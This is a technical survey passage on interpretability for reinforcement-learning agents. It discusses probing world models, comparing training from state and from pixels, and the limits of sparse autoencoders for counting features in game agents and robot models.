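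DreamerV3 keeps only part of the information in its images. According to *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026), training balances preserving sensory information against a penalty that favours predictable latent states, so storing random flicker adds more to the penalty than storing a steady drift. The same work compares DreamerV3 with two variants that have no image decoder and so don't have to reproduce every pixel. NE-Dreamer predicts the next output of its own image encoder, and R2-Dreamer matches its latent state to the encoder's current output. But slowly drifting clouds are easy to predict, so these objectives don't clearly exclude them either.

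An auxiliary loss can make a layer represent information that the controller never uses, so two agents with the same low-dimensional task, images and width can have different numbers of features.

### Reading state variables out of world models

Researchers usually test what a latent state contains by training a probe, a small model that predicts a known quantity from that state. A linear probe succeeds if the quantity lies along a fixed direction in the latent state, while a nonlinear probe can also detect quantities encoded in more complex ways.

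*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) probed two world models, IRIS and DIAMOND, on the video games Breakout and Pong. Nonlinear probes scored at most 0.06 higher than linear ones, so the games' variables were represented almost linearly. Interventions on these representations indicated that the models used them. This is consistent with a few variables being represented along a few directions, even though the input was an image.

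Angles can be harder to read. *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) probed two decoder-free models on PushT, in which an agent pushes a block into place. A linear probe read the block's angle better from the older model, LeWM, but a nonlinear probe read it much better from the new one. The new model therefore encoded the angle in a form that the linear probe could only partly recover. A circular code could cause this, because if the latent state is nearly the same at 1 degree and 359 degrees, no linear readout can return numbers as far apart as 1 and 359.

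A successful probe doesn't prove that the model learned the variable for the task. In the row of pixels at the start of this section, a linear probe could read the position directly from the image. Similarly, *RigidBench* (2026) found that an untrained copy of a video-generation model still scored above chance, because its input already had a spatial layout. Nonlinear probes narrowed the gap between the trained and untrained networks. Position could be read well from the trained model, but the velocity readout was weak.

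Features learned for an unrelated purpose can encode position about as accurately as those of a robot model. *Feedback World Model Enables Precise Guidance of Diffusion Policy* (2026) compared the latent state of a robot model with features from a network trained to classify photographs. On one manipulation task, both gave the object's position with an error of 30 millimetres, and their errors for the robot's hand differed by 5 millimetres.

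Probes also detect only the variables researchers choose to test. An accurate probe for the ball shows that the latent state contains the ball's position, but not whether the other dimensions encode the clouds. A probe for the clouds would test this, and running the same probe on an agent trained only on reward would show how much information about the clouds the auxiliary loss added.

### The same task from state and from pixels

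The cleanest way to isolate the effect of images is to train the same algorithm on the same task twice, once with the state variables and once with pixels. The driving and pendulum controllers of Wang and colleagues differed in too many other ways for this comparison.

*Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) compares how accurately DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM predict the future from pixels and from the true state. The models were less accurate from pixels, partly because velocity information was missing. When TD-MPC2 and LeWM received only one frame, their normalized velocity error rose to about 130 per cent. Supplying the true velocity with the image reduced it to between 1 and 2 per cent.

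Adding velocity closed only part of the gap in prediction accuracy and didn't reliably improve control. TD-MPC2's reward changed little, and LeWM's remained far below what it achieved from the state. DreamerV3's predictions didn't improve, and its reward fell. The study suggests this may be because DreamerV3 received the velocity when it processed a new observation but not when it predicted ahead. Images therefore make the other variables harder to represent in a form that supports long predictions, in addition to hiding the velocity.

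These results concern prediction and reward, so they don't show whether the models trained on pixels had more features or more mixed units. Testing that would require comparing a policy trained on pixels with one trained on state variables, with equal returns and equally wide final layers. If both final layers held similar features, the extra visual features would be confined to the earlier layers, and the low-dimensional argument could still apply near the output. If the final layer of the policy trained on pixels held many more features, it would still contain visual content beyond the state variables. The comparison would also require a way to count features that nobody has named in advance.

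## Whether sparse autoencoders can count the features in an agent

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) seem well suited to counting features because they find directions that nobody has named in advance. But finding thousands of directions in an agent's layer, many of them with a readable meaning, does not by itself show that the layer holds thousands of features in superposition. Some work on robots assumes superposition from the start. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) gives it as the reason for using an SAE, on the grounds that a policy represents far more quantities than a layer has coordinates.

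An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns a layer's activity h into n numbers, called latents:

zᵢ = ReLU(uᵢ·h + bᵢ).

The decoder gives each latent a direction vᵢ, usually of length 1, and rebuilds the activity as

ĥ = z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + zₙvₙ + c.

Training reduces the squared error |h − ĥ|² plus a penalty λ(z₁ + … + zₙ), and the penalty pushes most latents to zero on any one input. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest latents instead of using a penalty. In both versions the researcher chooses the dictionary size n before training, so it is not a finding about the network.

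Some latents never become active, and researchers call these dead. Researchers can count the live latents, but the count depends on n, on λ or k, and on the training method. *Beyond Task Success* (2026), for example, compares two kinds of robot model using SAEs with an extra loss term that trains unused latents to reconstruct what the active ones miss.

### One angle, any number of latents

Suppose a layer stores a pendulum's angle θ as the point (cos θ, sin θ). It holds one variable in two dimensions, without superposition. Now fit a TopK SAE that allows one active latent at a time and has N evenly spaced directions. If the activity lies at an angle δ from the nearest direction, the best value for that latent is cos δ, which leaves an error of sin δ. The worst case is halfway between two directions, where δ = π/N, so the worst relative error is

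sin(π/N).

| Latents | Arc covered by each latent | Worst relative error |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 90° | 0.71 |
| 8 | 45° | 0.38 |
| 32 | 11° | 0.10 |
| 128 | 3° | 0.02 |

A larger SAE dictionary always fits better, and every latent has a readable meaning such as "angle near 90 degrees". These latents look like the bumps a policy might use to build a complicated function of one variable, but the SAE produces them even if the network treats all ranges of the angle the same way.

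Even when two latents can be active at once, a larger dictionary still lowers the penalty, with diminishing gains. Two neighbouring directions can reconstruct any point between them exactly, and the sum of their values, averaged over the circle, is (N/π) tan(π/N), which is 1.27 for 4 latents, 1.05 for 8 and 1.006 for 24. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) trained SAEs with this kind of penalty on points from a circle. The loss kept falling slightly as latents covered shorter arcs, and it levelled off only after dozens of latents. When the distance from the centre also varied, between 0.5 and 2, extra latents soon stopped helping. The cosine and sine in a pendulum's observation always lie at distance 1, as in the case where extra latents helped, but deeper layers may distort the circle.

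An SAE that uses many latents on a common variable has fewer left for rare ones. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, because the most frequent feature, which was curved, took up most of the latents. They leave open whether this happens in real networks. If it happened in a controller, the SAE could split angle and velocity across hundreds of latents and still have none for a stumble. Counting latents would then overcount the state variables and undercount rare events.

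Counting dimensions avoids part of this problem. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) models a layer's activity as a sum of curved features, where feature i needs kᵢ dimensions. Superposition arises when the kᵢ add up to more than the layer's width. If a pendulum policy with a layer of width 64 stores the angle on a circle and the velocity along a line, the total is 2 + 1 = 3, however many latents an SAE uses. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues found that SAEs trained on the language model Llama 3.1 8B tend to spread a curved feature over many partly redundant latents, so they look for groups of latents that tend to be active together or to exclude each other. Robotics researchers have also begun to study features with more than one dimension, for example in *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation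 Models* (2026).

An SAE can also split features that aren't curved. Shi and colleagues describe an example by Makelov and colleagues in which the data come from two round clusters in 100 dimensions, and so have only two features by design. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower combined error and penalty than the best dictionary of two latents.

### Agents that play games

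DuPlessie's *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning Models* studies a small DQN agent that plays Ms. Pac-Man from single frames. It is a student research report that judges readability by inspecting a few latents by hand. The SAE reads the agent's last hidden layer, which has 512 units. It has 2,048 latents, with 50 active at a time. About 80 per cent of the latents never became active in a test of 1,000 games, which leaves roughly 410. That is fewer than the layer's 512 units, so the layer would have room for all the live latents without overlap even if each were a separate feature.

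The live latents also can't all be sparse. With 50 active on each input, the average live latent is active on about 12 per cent of inputs, and DuPlessie considers latents active on more than 10 per cent unlikely to be readable. His two examples are active much less often. Latent 55 is active on 1.05 per cent of frames, when the player moves left along the bottom of the screen, and latent 1410 on 2.39 per cent, when the player is losing its last life and its actions no longer matter.

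He concludes that the network must represent the loss of the last life in superposition, since the SAE could extract it. That doesn't follow, because an SAE can also extract a feature that has its own unit or a direction perpendicular to all the others. Comparing latent 1410 with each of the 512 units would test whether the feature has its own unit. The latent does suggest that the network distinguishes situations that make no difference to its reward, although an untrained network might too, because the frames look different.

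The follow-up slides *Characterizing Interpretable Features of Reinforcement Learning Models* (DuPlessie, 2025) report that, across 24 networks, SAEs trained on the best players consistently had 400 to 550 live latents, though latent count was only loosely related to performance (R² = 0.33). DuPlessie suggests that the game may need only about 400 features, that the network may avoid superposition and so stay near its 512 units, or that the SAEs may have failed to generalize. Training agents with last layers of 256 and 1,024 units would help separate the first two explanations. The wider network should still have about 400 live latents if that is all the game needs, but the count should roughly double if it follows the width. Repeating both measurements with larger dictionaries would show how much the count depends on the SAE itself.

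*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) did compare latents with units. It trained SAEs on the 32 channels at each square of the board, in the same network design that *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* later examined. Every readable latent corresponded to something that a single channel already represented. The latents for actions matched the agent's actions less well than the channels did, with F1 scores (which combine missed cases and false alarms) 5.9 per cent lower on average. Linear probes that used all the channels did about as well as single channels. These results support the third inference for the features tested, and they show that readable latents can come from a layer whose units are already readable.

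Shi and colleagues also describe a network that forecasts time series. Much of the SAE's dictionary stayed inactive, widening it changed performance by 0.214 per cent on average, and changing the dominant latents barely affected the forecast. The study's author concluded that the network didn't need superposition. This fits the low-dimensional argument, but it covers only one layer of one model, and a dictionary can also stay inactive because the SAE trained badly.

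Most SAEs learn only to reconstruct activity, whether or not the agent uses it. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies agents that must discover the hidden rule of a game. It adds a term to the SAE's loss so that a linear readout can predict the agent's action scores from the latents, which favours latents related to behaviour.

### Robot models

Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, trained a TopK SAE on OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter robot model that takes images and instructions. The SAE has 2,048 latents, 64 of them active at a time. The researchers recorded activity from an early layer, averaged over image positions, during 500 attempts at ten simulated tasks, and 51.6 per cent of the attempts succeeded. OpenVLA is built on the language model Llama 2 7B, whose layers are 4,096 units wide. The SAE has half as many latents as the layer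 has dimensions, so it can't show that features outnumber dimensions, even if the latents are readable.

The latents predicted failure about as well as the layer's raw activity. The chance of ranking a failed attempt above a successful one was 0.81 with latents and 0.80 with raw activity. The SAE therefore kept the information that predicts failure, but many other ways of rewriting the activity would keep it too.

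Some single latents track outcomes closely. Of the 30 attempts in which latent 480 was most active, 29 failed, and its activity was high when the robot stayed almost still near an object. Latent 467 has the same failure rate, but its description refers to putting two pots on a stove, a task at which the robot succeeded only 12 per cent of the time. A latent that was active only during this task would have about 26 failures among its top 30 attempts. Latent 480 is harder to explain this way because its top attempts come from four tasks. Written descriptions of 12 pairs of latents and tasks predicted activity on new clips with an average score of 0.76, compared with 0.58 for shuffled descriptions. These associations don't establish that the latents cause the failures.

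According to Rogers and colleagues, Swann and colleagues found that changing some latents steered the robot. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) links latents to events in the robot's movements and tests them with interventions. Swann and colleagues also found latents specific to single episodes. An SAE trained on more episodes might learn more of these, which would raise the count without any change in the robot model.

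### Different seeds and random directions

On the circle, two SAEs trained on the same layer can find different latents, which should not happen if latents were the network's own features. Rotating a set of eight evenly spaced directions by 20 degrees gives an equally good dictionary, in which the latent for "near 90 degrees" becomes one for "near 110 degrees". Bhalla and colleagues offer this kind of freedom as an explanation for why SAEs trained from different random seeds can disagree.

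The amount of disagreement between SAEs varies. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples of a language model's activity with one trained on 500 million tokens. The SAEs had the same number of latents and differed only in their training data. Those trained on much less data often reconstructed the activity nearly as well as the 500-million-token SAE, but in one configuration only 2 per cent of latents strictly matched at 5 million tokens and 29 per cent at 50 million. They also describe work by Gerasimov and colleagues, in which latents that changed between seeds carried little of the signal and clustered in subspaces that did recur. In another experiment that Shi and colleagues report, 94 per cent of latents had a similar direction in a second SAE trained from a different seed. Where directions change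 but the space they span doesn't, the dimension of that space is a better candidate for a feature count than the number of latents.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tested how many known features SAEs recover from synthetic data with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them active at a time. The SAEs had the correct number of latents. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of them, while three other designs recovered almost none despite explaining about two thirds of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43 per cent and the others 7 to 9 per cent, mostly the most common features. The Ms. Pac-Man and OpenVLA studies both used TopK SAEs, but the result for unequally common features is more relevant to them because a robot's collisions are much rarer than its ordinary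 movements.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on language models while restricting what the SAEs could learn. Some SAEs kept random decoder directions fixed, some kept the encoder's directions fixed, and some let each decoder direction move no more than about 37 degrees from its random start. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for readability against 0.90 for fully trained ones, 0.69 against 0.72 for finding named concepts with a few latents, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour. The rest of each restricted SAE still learned from the data, and Shi and colleagues cite a test on a specific language task where fixed random directions did much worse than trained ones. Even so, high readability scores are weak evidence that the directions belong to the network.

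### Evidence that would support a count

Control tasks have an advantage over language because researchers usually know the state variables. According to Shi and colleagues, Karvonen and colleagues used a similar advantage with a network trained on chess transcripts, scoring how well latents identified properties of the board and how well the most precise latents reconstructed those properties in new games.

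| Method | Identifying properties | Reconstructing the board |
|---|---:|---:|
| Best SAEs, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| SAEs, untrained network | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Linear probes, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The comparison with an untrained network shows that the latents reflect something the trained network learned, and the probes show that the SAEs missed much of it. An untrained network could be a stronger baseline in control. A pendulum policy with random weights already receives the cosine and sine of the angle, and its hidden layer will usually preserve a distorted circle, so an SAE should find latents such as "angle near 90 degrees" before any training.

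To judge whether latents are separate features, it is more informative to look at which states activate them than to show that the state predicts them, because every latent in a policy without memory is a function of the observation. Latents that cover neighbouring patches of states and are never active together probably describe one curved feature, while those that can be active in any combination are better candidates for separate features.

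The layer's effective rank helps interpret the number of latents. For the circle, the rank stays at 2 whether the SAE has 8 latents or 128. For the Ms. Pac-Man network, 410 live latents could support opposite conclusions depending on the rank. If the rank were near 512, there would be room for all of them to have perpendicular directions. If it were 60, which is within the range that Kumar and colleagues found for Atari networks, the latents would have to overlap, and they could be either separate features or pieces of a few curved ones. However, effective rank can miss rare features because it ignores the weakest directions of activity.

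Interventions can show which latents affect behaviour, but changing one latent at a time may mislead. When the pendulum is at 90 degrees, the activity on the circle is (0, 1). Raising the latent for 0 degrees by 1 gives (1, 1), a point that no angle produces. Moving along the circle requires lowering one latent while raising another. Bhalla and colleagues moved a language model's activity along similar curves, and its outputs changed smoothly. Interventions also tend to give a smaller count than reconstruction. The last hidden layer of the Ms. Pac-Man network affects the game only through nine action values. Each value is a weighted sum of the layer's 512 units, so the 410 live latents have at most nine independent effects on what the agent does next.
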